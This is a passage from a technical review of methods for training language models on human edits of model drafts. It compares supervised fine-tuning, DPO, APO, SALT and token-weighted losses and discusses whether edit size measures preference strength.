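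In another version, the expert wrote several complete answers and returned the one that improved least on the draft. GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a model trained on these answers to those of the untrained model 67% of the time. The figure was 56% after training on ordinary comparisons, in which a simulated judge chose between two of the model's own drafts. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. But even the expert's least improved answer is a complete text in the expert's style, so it contains much more information than a person's small edit.

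CoRLL also worked when some edits made the text worse. When the expert couldn't improve a draft, Tucker and colleagues had it return its best attempt anyway and labeled that attempt as better. As the drafts improved, the share of wrong labels rose to more than 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant, yet the final models were almost as good as those trained without such errors. Many of the wrong labels probably involved two texts of similar quality, which would do less harm than an editor consistently making the same kind of mistake. The experiments compared CoRLL with other preference training, not with imitation.

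### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues take up the dispute directly and ask under what conditions each method works. With $q$ again standing for users' edits and $\pi_*$ for the ideal model, which is the original model adjusted to favor drafts that need little editing, the balance condition from the first section reads:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

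If the ideal model is three times as likely to write the short email as the long one, users must turn the long one into the short one three times as often as the reverse.

The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few steps. A record with these two texts can arise in two ways. Either the original model drafted $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model drafted $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the edited text is the first case's share of the total:

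$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

The balance equation allows one to replace $q(y' \mid y)$ with $\pi_*(y')$ and $q(y \mid y')$ with $\pi_*(y)$. The ideal model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-c(y)/\beta}$, where $c$ is the expected edit cost, so the factors of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

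$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative edit cost as the reward, which justifies using DPO even though the model wrote only one of the two texts.

The condition rules out habits that only go one way. If a user sometimes cuts "kindly" but never adds it, the left side of the balance equation has a zero in its denominator, while the right side is finite for any text the model can write, so the two sides can't be equal.

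### How far one round of edits goes

Misra and colleagues make a second assumption: whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of turning it into the best answer. From the two assumptions they derive a contraction lemma:

$$\| q \circ \pi - \pi_* \|_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\, \| \pi - \pi_* \|_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution of texts after users edit the drafts of model $\pi$. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each text. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

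If $\gamma$ is 0.2, editing closes at least a fifth of the gap. A model at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal yields edited texts at a distance of at most 0.4. If a new model learns to write exactly those texts and users edit its drafts, the distance falls to at most 0.32. After ten such rounds, at most 11% of the original gap remains. But a developer who trains once on stored records gets only one round.

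The lemma holds because balanced editing leaves the ideal distribution unchanged, and at least a fifth of the edited texts are now the same best answer regardless of the draft. Only the remaining texts, at most four fifths, can still differ from the ideal because of the drafts.

This $\gamma$ differs from the $\alpha$ of coactive learning. A user who always achieves half of the possible improvement has an $\alpha$ of 0.5, but their $\gamma$ is 0 if they never reach the best answer, and the lemma then guarantees no progress. The theory is therefore a better fit for users who sometimes reach the best answer than for users who always stop early.

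### Three bounds

For each method, Misra and colleagues prove how many records are enough to come close to the ideal model. For supervised fine-tuning, their upper limit on the distance from the ideal model has one part that shrinks as records accumulate and another that doesn't. The second part is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the original model and the ideal one, which is the gap left after one round of edits. If users usually reach the best answer, or the original model is already close to ideal, this part is negligible and supervised fine-tuning is the best choice. Otherwise, more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this part. Because the result is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that supervised fine-tuning must do badly.

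The bound for DPO has no such remainder and doesn't depend on $\gamma$. The sufficient number of records depends on how well the recorded pairs cover the texts that a trained model might write. It also grows very quickly with the largest reward difference that the models under consideration can represent. Raising that difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the sufficient number of records by almost 900. DPO can thus learn from partial edits in principle but may need a great many of them.

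Reinforcement learning against a predicted edit cost doesn't need the balance equation. Its requirements depend on how complicated the cost is and how often the original model already writes what the ideal model would. It works best when a simple formula can predict the cost.

### Strong and weak simulated users

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues used two kinds of simulated user on CIPHER's summary and email tasks. A strong user enforces every preference in each edit. A weak user enforces only some of them, chosen at random, so a draft that should be brief, informal and full of emojis may only become shorter. Both would accept the same ideal text. The strong user edited all the drafts in the final test, even when the weak user had supplied the training data. The table gives the average edit cost as a fraction of the draft's length.

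| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, the SFT results matched the theory's prediction. Training on complete edits removed almost half of the editing, while training on partial edits removed almost none. On emails, partial edits made little difference to SFT.

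The evidence that DPO handles partial edits better is weaker. DPO beat SFT on weak users' summaries, 0.83 to 0.93, but SFT's result varied widely across three runs. When Misra and colleagues used a different language model as the user in the final test, the two methods scored about the same, 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT. On emails, DPO did better with both user models.

With the strong user's summaries, DPO was worse than no training. The theory doesn't explain why DPO did better with the weak user's edits. DPO models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions. Adding the SFT loss to DPO brought the cost well below that of SFT alone, so the pairs contained useful information.

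The combined loss was by far the best method on summaries with either user, but on the weak user's emails it was no better than an untrained model. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have balanced the two losses badly, since they set the balance by how well the model predicted other edits. Choosing among the finished models during use gave 0.37 on the weak user's emails. They favor this approach because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall, but only by a small margin in the main test (0.159 against 0.161). Both ways of combining methods had much smaller worst-case shortfalls than SFT or DPO alone.

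### What a test with people would need to show

Misra and colleagues call for a human study. A simulated weak user who ignores preferences at random is only a guess at how people edit. Real people might always fix the same obvious faults and never get to the others.

A study would first need to measure how much of the possible improvement people's edits achieve. Participants could edit drafts for their own use and later take as long as they want to make the same texts as good as possible. If they then rated the draft, the first edit and the later version without knowing which was which, their ratings would give an estimate of $\alpha$. A value near 1 would support Dong and colleagues' view of the user's edited version as a gold standard, at least for that kind of text.

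Comparing the methods would require two sets of records, one from people in a hurry and one from people with plenty of time. The theory predicts that haste will hurt a model trained by imitation more than one trained on pairs. Participants would have to both rate and edit the new drafts, because people who tolerate flaws leave bad drafts unedited, which makes a model look better than it is.

The balance equation needs a separate check. A translation company could do this at little cost by sending some finished post-edits to other editors as if they were machine drafts, and counting how often those editors restore the machine's original wording.

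## Whether small edits make good training pairs

People who edit a draft usually keep most of it. In clinical notes that doctors and scribes edited for the company Abridge, only about 6% of the tokens in the edited versions differed from the draft. Researchers disagree about whether two texts this similar make a good preference pair. If they differ in only a few words, those words must be what the editor objected to, and the model has little else to learn from. But a loss like DPO depends only on the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two texts, and training on nearly identical texts can lower both probabilities.

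*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the same split in DPO research in general. Some methods choose pairs with the largest gap in quality between the two answers, and others choose pairs with the smallest difference in wording. *DCRM* (2025) combines the two aims by measuring the difference in reward between the two answers relative to the distance between them, which includes both the edit distance and the difference in the probabilities the model gives them. By that standard, correcting "Thursday" to "Friday" is an excellent edit, since changing one word makes the email usable.

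### Revisions by a stronger model

The best-known evidence that small differences make good training pairs comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They argue that two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and that a model may learn any of these differences. Their method, CLAIR, has a language model improve an answer while changing as little as possible. GPT-4-turbo, not a person, revised answers by Llama 3 8B. In one example, the draft said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. The revision corrected this to three but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

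The CLAIR paper tests the idea with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The first contains the CLAIR revisions. For the second, Llama wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The third uses existing judgements of other models' answers. The fourth is a control, in which GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt from scratch and its answer is ranked above Llama's. The control's preferred answers come from the same strong model as CLAIR's, but they aren't revisions.

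They trained Llama on each dataset with several losses, including a new one, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_{y'}) + \sigma(r_y), \qquad r_y = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO only widens the gap in probability between the two texts. APO-zero pushes the preferred text above its starting probability and the other text below its own. A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both, with the same two terms that Dhaipule and colleagues used on Amazon's outdated post-edits.

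The table gives the average edit distance between the two texts in a pair, the share of distinct tokens they have in common, and the gain on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The benchmark's June and August 2024 versions contain different questions. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

| Preferred answer | Edit distance, characters | Shared tokens | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
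|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | 1,108 | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | 1,258 | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Better of two other models' answers | 1,203 | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | 1,607 | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. The average gain over all 18 checkpoints was 2.93 points. In the control, training on the fresh answers with either loss in the table made the model worse, so strong preferred answers weren't enough. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that CLAIR succeeded mainly because each revision closely matched its draft.

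That conclusion doesn't easily apply to human edits. The revisions changed 1,108 characters on average, while the edit to the meeting email changed 27. The pairs of Llama answers were almost as similar as the CLAIR pairs, so similarity alone can't explain CLAIR's lead over them. With DPO, the CLAIR pairs did much worse than the pairs of Llama answers in June and about equally well in August. Similar pairs were most useful with a loss that separately specified what should happen to each text.

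### What cancels in the DPO loss

The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of the $i$-th word of $y$ since the start of training, the quantity inside the DPO loss for the meeting email is

$$\beta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{8} \ell_i(y') - \sum_{i=1}^{11} \ell_i(y)\right] = \beta\left[\sum_{i=6}^{8} \ell_i(y') - \sum_{i=6}^{11} \ell_i(y)\right]$$

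The first five words cancel because each follows the same prompt and the same earlier words in both texts. The shared words after "Friday" and "Thursday" don't cancel exactly. "Please", for example, follows "Friday" in one text and "Thursday" in the other, so the model may give it a different probability in each.

The problem with small edits comes from the words that both texts share after the first change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed two texts that differ in a single word in the middle. In their simplified model, one step of DPO doesn't change the probability of the words before the edit. It raises the probability of the new word but lowers that of the words after it, even in the preferred text.

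This happens because training pushes a word less strongly when its probability is already close to 1. Suppose the model gives "Please" a probability of 0.9 after "Friday" and 0.8 after "Thursday". DPO pushes it up in the edited email with a strength of 0.1 and down in the draft with a strength of 0.2. If the same parameters produce both predictions, the net effect is to make "Please" less likely. Each such drop is small, but if enough text follows the change, the drops can add up to more than the gain at "Friday".

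The argument holds only if the model assigns the shared words a higher probability in the preferred text than in the rejected one. If the rejected text is the model's own draft, the opposite seems at least as likely, and training would then make the shared words more probable.

A more general version doesn't need this assumption. Let $g'$ and $g$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the edited text and the draft, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. After a small DPO step, the changes are approximately

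$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g'\|^2 - \langle g', g\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g', g\rangle - \|g\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number and $\langle g', g\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If $\|g'\|^2$ is 4, $\|g\|^2$ is 9 and $\langle g', g\rangle$ is 5, the edited text changes by $-C$ and the draft by $-4C$. The gap has widened, as DPO requires, but both texts have become less probable. Yuan and colleagues show that the overlap $\langle g', g\rangle$ tends to grow with the number of words the texts share.

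They tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more probable. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred answer became less probable, and its probability fell further with a longer continuation, as the theory predicted. But the measured gradients didn't meet the theory's condition for a fall in these cases. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their approximation is too rough.

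They also report that Pal and colleagues had seen the probability of preferred texts fall when the edit distance within pairs was small. To counter this, Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO whenever the preferred text's probability drops below its starting value.

### Where the probability goes

When both texts in a pair become less probable, other texts must become more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred text's probability. This fall does little harm if the probability moves to texts that are just as good.

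They found that probability can also move to texts with the opposite meaning. They trained small models to prefer one single-word answer to another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training pushes the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the two words. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the difference may have little to do with refusing.

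Razin and colleagues saw the same thing happen with whole answers. They had Llama 3 8B write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

An editor who polishes an already acceptable draft produces this kind of pair. But edit distance was a poor predictor of whether training would lower the preferred text's probability. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs sorted by edit distance, the preferred texts gained probability in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. However, the pairs came from general preference datasets of separately written answers, so few were probably as similar as a draft and a light edit of it.

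A measure based on the model's internal vectors, CHES, ranked the groups correctly. If $H'$ is the sum of the vectors the model computes along the preferred text, and $H$ the corresponding sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H', H\rangle - \|H'\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. In pairs with high scores, the rejected text is often longer than the preferred one, which suggests that shortening a draft is riskier than lengthening it. If every word had the same vector of length 1, the edit to the meeting email would score $8 \times 11 - 8^2 = 24$, and the reverse edit would score $11 \times 8 - 11^2 = -33$. Real vectors vary, and nobody has tested this prediction on the edits discussed here.

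Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. But filtering edit records this strictly would discard 19 out of 20, so the added loss is more practical when human edits are scarce.

Later work has sought losses that are less sensitive to the rejected text. *Rethinking DPO* finds that both an added likelihood term and its own variant, BDPO, let the preferred text gain probability because the rejected text no longer dominates the loss. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports the same problem in reasoning models. Models reasoned less well after DPO training on pairs that favored shorter chains of reasoning, which the paper attributes to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected chains moving together. In one of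 its example pairs, both chains solve an equation by the same steps.

### Training on the changed words

A program can work out from an edit record which words the editor kept, removed and added, information that an ordinary preference pair lacks. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) uses this information in a method called SALT. The data came from an Abridge product that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts during their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. A short edit could determine the meaning of a note. For two patients, the draft said only "chest pain", and the editors wrote "Confirms chest pain" for one and "Denies chest pain" for the other.

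Because the software didn't log keystrokes, SALT first lines up the two texts with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm. It then applies one of two losses to each word, depending on what the editor did with it. If $p$ is the probability the model gives the word in its context, the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, makes the word more probable, and the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, makes it less probable. The table applies these losses to the meeting email.

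| Text | Words | What the user did | Loss according to the description | Loss in the printed equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Thursday, kindly, your, attendance | Removed them | $-\log(1-p)$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |
| Draft | The meeting is moved to, Please, confirm | Kept them | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$ |
| Edited text | The meeting is moved to, Please, confirm | Kept them | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$ |
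| Edited text | Friday | Added it | $-\log p$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |

The last row contains a contradiction. Yao and colleagues write that SALT should make added words more probable, but with a positive weight their equation would make them less probable. Their appendix also gives removed words a weight of −1. Multiplying the unlikelihood loss by −1 reverses its effect, so the model would learn to repeat the words the editor deleted. The weight would make sense with the ordinary loss, which may be what the code uses. The trained models did repeat fewer of the removed words, so the mistakes are probably in the notation. A loss that follows the description is

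$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{removed}} \log\big(1 - \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big) - \sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \sum_j \log \pi(y'_j \mid x, y'_{<j})$$

with every weight set to 1. Kept words count twice, once in each text. DPO penalizes the shared words in the draft, while SALT rewards them there too. The penalty on a removed word also fades as the word becomes improbable. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.01 it adds only 0.01.

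The alignment can cause training to penalize the wrong word. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT penalizes "takes" and rewards "take", although the draft's mistake was to say that the patient takes aspirin at all.

### SALT on notes from ten physicians

The edited notes came from 215 conversations with patients of 10 physicians. Yao and colleagues trained on 70 notes from seven of the physicians, which gave 1,279 short passages, each with a draft and an edited version. T5-small, the model that had written the drafts, had already learned the task from a much larger set of conversations.

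After supervised fine-tuning on the edited passages, the model's new summaries scored 57.8 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the editors' versions. After SALT, they scored 58.4. The score for medical terms rose from 61.0 to 62.1. For both measures, the margins of error overlap. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the SALT model used about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed. It also used 7% fewer of the words they had added, but more of the medical terms they had added.

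Yao and colleagues also tried SALT on ordinary reference summaries, treating them as if they were edits of the model's drafts. These "imitation edits" changed 46% of the tokens, compared with 6% for the real edits. To keep training stable, the researchers had to ignore isolated differences and discard about a fifth of the data. Small edits are therefore an advantage for a method that penalizes individual words, because most of the differences in a complete rewrite aren't mistakes.

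The comparison with DPO used a different model, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The last column of the table shows the share of test pairs in which the edited text gained more probability during training than the draft did.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Edited text gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.381 | 0.292 | 36.8% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.379 | 0.301 | 48.4% |
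| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.372 | 0.291 | 53.2% |
| SALT | 0.394 | 0.320 | 59.1% |

METEOR is another measure of overlap with the edited text. DPO did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on both measures, and SALT did better. DPO is meant to raise the likelihood of the edited text relative to the draft, but it did so on about half of new pairs (last column), no better than chance. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the many words the two texts share, which DPO penalizes along with the wrong ones.

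However, the model was tiny, and the comparison has no margins of error. Yao and colleagues also didn't try DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss, which did well on Berger and colleagues' post-edits. SALT includes such a loss, so part of its lead may come from that loss rather than from penalizing individual words.

### Giving the changed words more weight

Another option is to keep DPO but give the changed words more weight. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLHF-V*, using human corrections to a model's descriptions of images. Annotators fixed only the passages that didn't match the picture, such as a mention of a person who wasn't there. They worked on answers to about 1,400 prompts, and an average answer had 64 words and between two and three corrected passages. In the DPO loss, Yu and colleagues replaced each text's log-probability with a weighted average of its tokens'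 log-probabilities, counting corrected tokens five times as much as the rest.

They then had people check 146 answers from each model. Without training on the corrections, 65.1% of answers contained something that wasn't in the image. Training on them with ordinary DPO reduced this to 57.5%, and the weighted version reduced it to 55.5%. The difference is only about three answers, so the weighting may not matter much. The more important result is that ordinary DPO worked on small human edits, which one might doubt given the theory of displacement.

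Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections helped about as much as roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project. But the ranked pairs involved different answers and annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small differences.

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to code, using model-generated pairs of programs. It splits each pair into a shared beginning, a middle that differs and a shared ending. When a model continued from the correct middle, 90% of its programs worked, compared with 3% when it continued from the wrong one. The loss doubles the weight of the middle and leaves out the ending of the rejected program, which is where Yuan and colleagues' analysis locates the damage.

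Focusing on the changed words helps only if they aren't weighted too heavily. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 31.2% before training, 31.0% after ordinary DPO and 33.9% after Focused-DPO. Putting the rejected ending back into the loss lowered the score on the simpler HumanEval+ benchmark from 87.8% to 86.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. Raising the weight of the middle from 2 to 5 lowered the HumanEval+ score to 76.8%, below the untrained model's 84.1%.

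Researchers still advocate finer-grained training. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) argues that a single reward for a whole answer is poorly suited to models that describe images, because the details these models invent are often a small part of an otherwise accurate description.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The study of image corrections comes close to a decisive test because people made the corrections and the researchers compared two losses on the same data. But they didn't include new answers that people wrote to the same prompts, so the study can't show whether similarity to the draft helped. They also didn't train a model on the corrected answers alone.

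A better experiment would start with several thousand drafts from the model to be trained. One person would edit each draft, and another person with similar skills would answer the same prompt without seeing the draft. Judges would rate both texts without knowing which was which, and the researchers would keep only the prompts for which the two were equally good. Each draft would then be the rejected text in two pairs, one with its edited version and one with the independent answer. This is the CLAIR control with people in place of GPT-4-turbo, and with the preferred answers matched for quality.

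The researchers would train copies of the model on each set of pairs with three different losses: DPO, DPO plus a supervised fine-tuning loss, and a word-level loss like SALT. They would also fine-tune copies on the preferred texts alone. If the edited pairs gave better results with all three losses, small differences would be valuable in themselves. If they gave worse results with ordinary DPO but better results with the other two, the problem would be the DPO loss rather than the edits. If fine-tuning on the edited texts alone worked just as well, there would be little reason to keep the drafts for training.

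The researchers should also record the probability the model assigns to the edited texts throughout training, separately for edits that shorten a draft and edits that lengthen it. That would show whether displacement occurs with real edits and whether it depends on length, as CHES suggests.

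## Whether heavier editing shows a stronger preference

A preference pair records that the editor preferred $y'$ to $y$, but not by how much. A developer could estimate the strength of the preference from the size of the edit and give heavily edited pairs more weight in training. This assumes that people edit more heavily when their preference is stronger, which can be tested on drafts that people have both rated and edited.

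### Ratings against edit distance

In their comparison of human and simulated users, Gröner and Chiou had 30 people rate each summary from 0 to 100 for how well it suited its audience, and then edit it. Among the summaries each person edited, the ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with edit distance, so they account for about a tenth of the variation in editing (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The correlation was only slightly stronger, at 0.37, with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

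Professional writers produced almost the same figure. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) describes the LAMP dataset, for which 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by three language models. The correlation between the writers' scores for the original paragraphs and the edit distance was −0.31. Paragraphs that scored 2 out of 10 received 10.2 edits on average, and those that scored 10 received 2.4. But the writers scored the originals after editing them, so a writer who had made many changes may have given the original a lower score because of it, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

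In translation, different people can do the rating and the editing. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) provides ratings and edits for Wikipedia sentences in ten language pairs, with six ratings for each test sentence.

| Language pair | Average rating, 0–100 | Average HTER | Correlation for single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 82.6 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Romanian–English | 69.2 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
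| English–Japanese | 68.0 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| English–Czech | 66.9 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| English–Chinese | 62.9 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| Estonian–English | 60.1 | 0.29 | −0.61 |
| Pashto–English | 53.5 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| Khmer–English | 46.6 | 0.65 | −0.49 |
| Nepali–English | 36.5 | 0.66 | −0.54 |

The averages in the two middle columns have a correlation of about −0.90. For single sentences, the correlation is much weaker in every language pair and almost disappears in English–Japanese. Edit size is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems over a thousand sentences, but it is a poor measure of how bad a single draft was. This is a problem for training weights, which have to be set for each record.

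People also edit drafts they think highly of. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians assessed 494 notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. They rated 200 of the notes "extremely" accurate, the top score, but left only 104 unedited, so they must have edited at least 96 of those 200.

### Why the link is weak

A serious fault can need only a small correction, as with the wrong day in the meeting email. In one of Fomicheva and colleagues' examples, a man in a cage rubs the rusted bars, but the Chinese translation says he rubs a rusted pub. The raters gave it 33 out of 100, but the post-editor only had to replace one word. The translation of another sentence, about two fighters who battle to a standstill, was correct but stiff. It scored 73, and the post-editor rewrote it so thoroughly that its HTER was 1.00.

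The size of an edit also depends on how easy the change is to make. *HelpSteer3* raised the suspicion that annotators cut text because deleting is easier than writing, and there is some evidence for this from medicine. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), five doctors each corrected 285 notes and counted the errors. Editing time correlated more strongly with the number of omissions (0.77) than with the number of incorrect statements (0.54), probably because a missing fact has to be typed, while a wrong one can often just be deleted. Someone in a hurry may therefore cut an unnecessary sentence but leave out a missing one, even if the omission bothers them more. In LAMP, 18% of the edits were mainly deletions and only 8% were mainly insertions.

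As with translations, the amount of editing also depends on the editor's habits. When three of the LAMP writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) describes one doctor who edited only when a note had substantial problems and another who edited extensively. Software can also add to the editing, as when clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had to restructure some drafts to fit the record system's format.

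The worst drafts may not appear in the data. If an email takes a minute to write from scratch, a user will discard a draft they expect to need more than a minute of editing, and a tool that stores only edited drafts will have no record of it. The heaviest edits in such data therefore come from drafts that were worth keeping, whereas the assumption treats them as signs of the worst drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. Coding tools do log the deletion when a programmer discards a suggestion.

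### Distances that fit effort better

Some researchers have tried to improve the measure itself. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, start from the observation that people move and paste whole passages, which ordinary edit distance counts character by character. They use a compression algorithm that reads a text from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the longest run of characters that has already occurred. If $\mathrm{LZ}$ is the number of pieces, the distance is

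$$d(y \to y') = \mathrm{LZ}(y \,\#\, y') - \mathrm{LZ}(y)$$

where $y \,\#\, y'$ is the draft followed by a separator and the edited text. Swapping the two sentences of the meeting email adds only a few pieces, instead of ten word operations, because the algorithm can copy most of each sentence from the draft in one go.

To test compression distance, Devatine and Abraham gave four accountants 200 AI-written answers to correct, along with an expert's answer to each question. Compression distance had a correlation of 0.71 with editing time, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. When they appended the expert's answer to the draft, so that pasting from it counted as copying, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.59. This second comparison is unfair to Levenshtein distance, which counts any appended text the editor didn't use as a deletion, and comparing each measure's best result gives 0.81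 against 0.68. On the English–Spanish translations that Scarton and colleagues had collected, the two measures were about equal, perhaps because the translators' software didn't support moving blocks of text.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an edit distance that gives more weight to correcting a fact or rewriting the meaning than to a surface edit. Correcting an experiment's temperature from 273 K to 298 K changes two characters, but the editor has to notice the error and perhaps look up the right value. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, this distance correlated with editing time at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for compression distance.

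Both measures are better guides to editing time, but neither paper tests whether they are also better guides to how much the person disliked the draft. Fang and colleagues' weights are at least a step toward measuring dislike, because they depend on the kind of edit.

### Sorting edits by type

Lan and colleagues describe a scheme, common in research on revision, that separates surface edits from edits that change the meaning. Surface edits improve fluency or formatting. Edits that change the meaning add information (elaboration), correct or support a fact (verification), or remove redundancy and complexity (simplification). In the meeting email, changing the day is a verification edit and the three deletions are simplification edits. Ranking these edits by the importance of their type would put the one-word correction first, even though it is the smallest.

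Chakrabarty and colleagues built their categories from writers' objections to AI prose. Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and labeled each problem in their own words, and the researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. The table roughly matches these categories to the general scheme. The percentages are shares of the LAMP edits, and the three categories without a percentage make up the remaining 17%.

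| General scheme | Nearest category for AI prose |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Awkward word choice (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), inconsistent tense |
| Formatting | None |
| Elaboration | Lack of specificity and detail |
| Verification | None |
| Simplification | Unnecessary exposition (18%), purple prose |
| None | Cliché (17%) |

The general scheme classifies edits by what the editor was trying to do. The writers' categories describe what was wrong with the draft, which is closer to what a model needs to learn, but they suit only fiction. Because fiction contains few facts to verify, they would have no category for an error such as a wrong meeting day.

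Some types of edit are also better indicators of quality than others. Paragraphs with higher scores had fewer edits for awkward wording and cliché, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and lack of detail. Two paragraphs with equally large edits can therefore differ in quality if one edit removed clichés and the other trimmed explanations.

Writers can label the same problem differently. When three writers objected to a comparison of numbers on a scale to an unsolvable riddle, two called it a cliché and one called it unnecessary exposition, and both labels are fair. Lan and colleagues note that published labeling schemes overlap but differ in detail, and that some leave categories without definitions or examples, so labels from one dataset may not carry over to another.

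### A reward model trained on the writers' edits

LAMP includes a score for each paragraph before and after editing, which most edit records lack. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which counts 1,282 pairs in the dataset, used it to train three reward models. The first learned only which paragraph in each pair was the edited one, the second learned to predict the scores, and the third learned both. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, they agreed with the human choice 67.7%, 73.4% and 74.3% of the time, respectively. This suggests that scores provide useful information beyond which text is better. But almost all of the gap between the first two models comes from one test set with only 144 comparisons.

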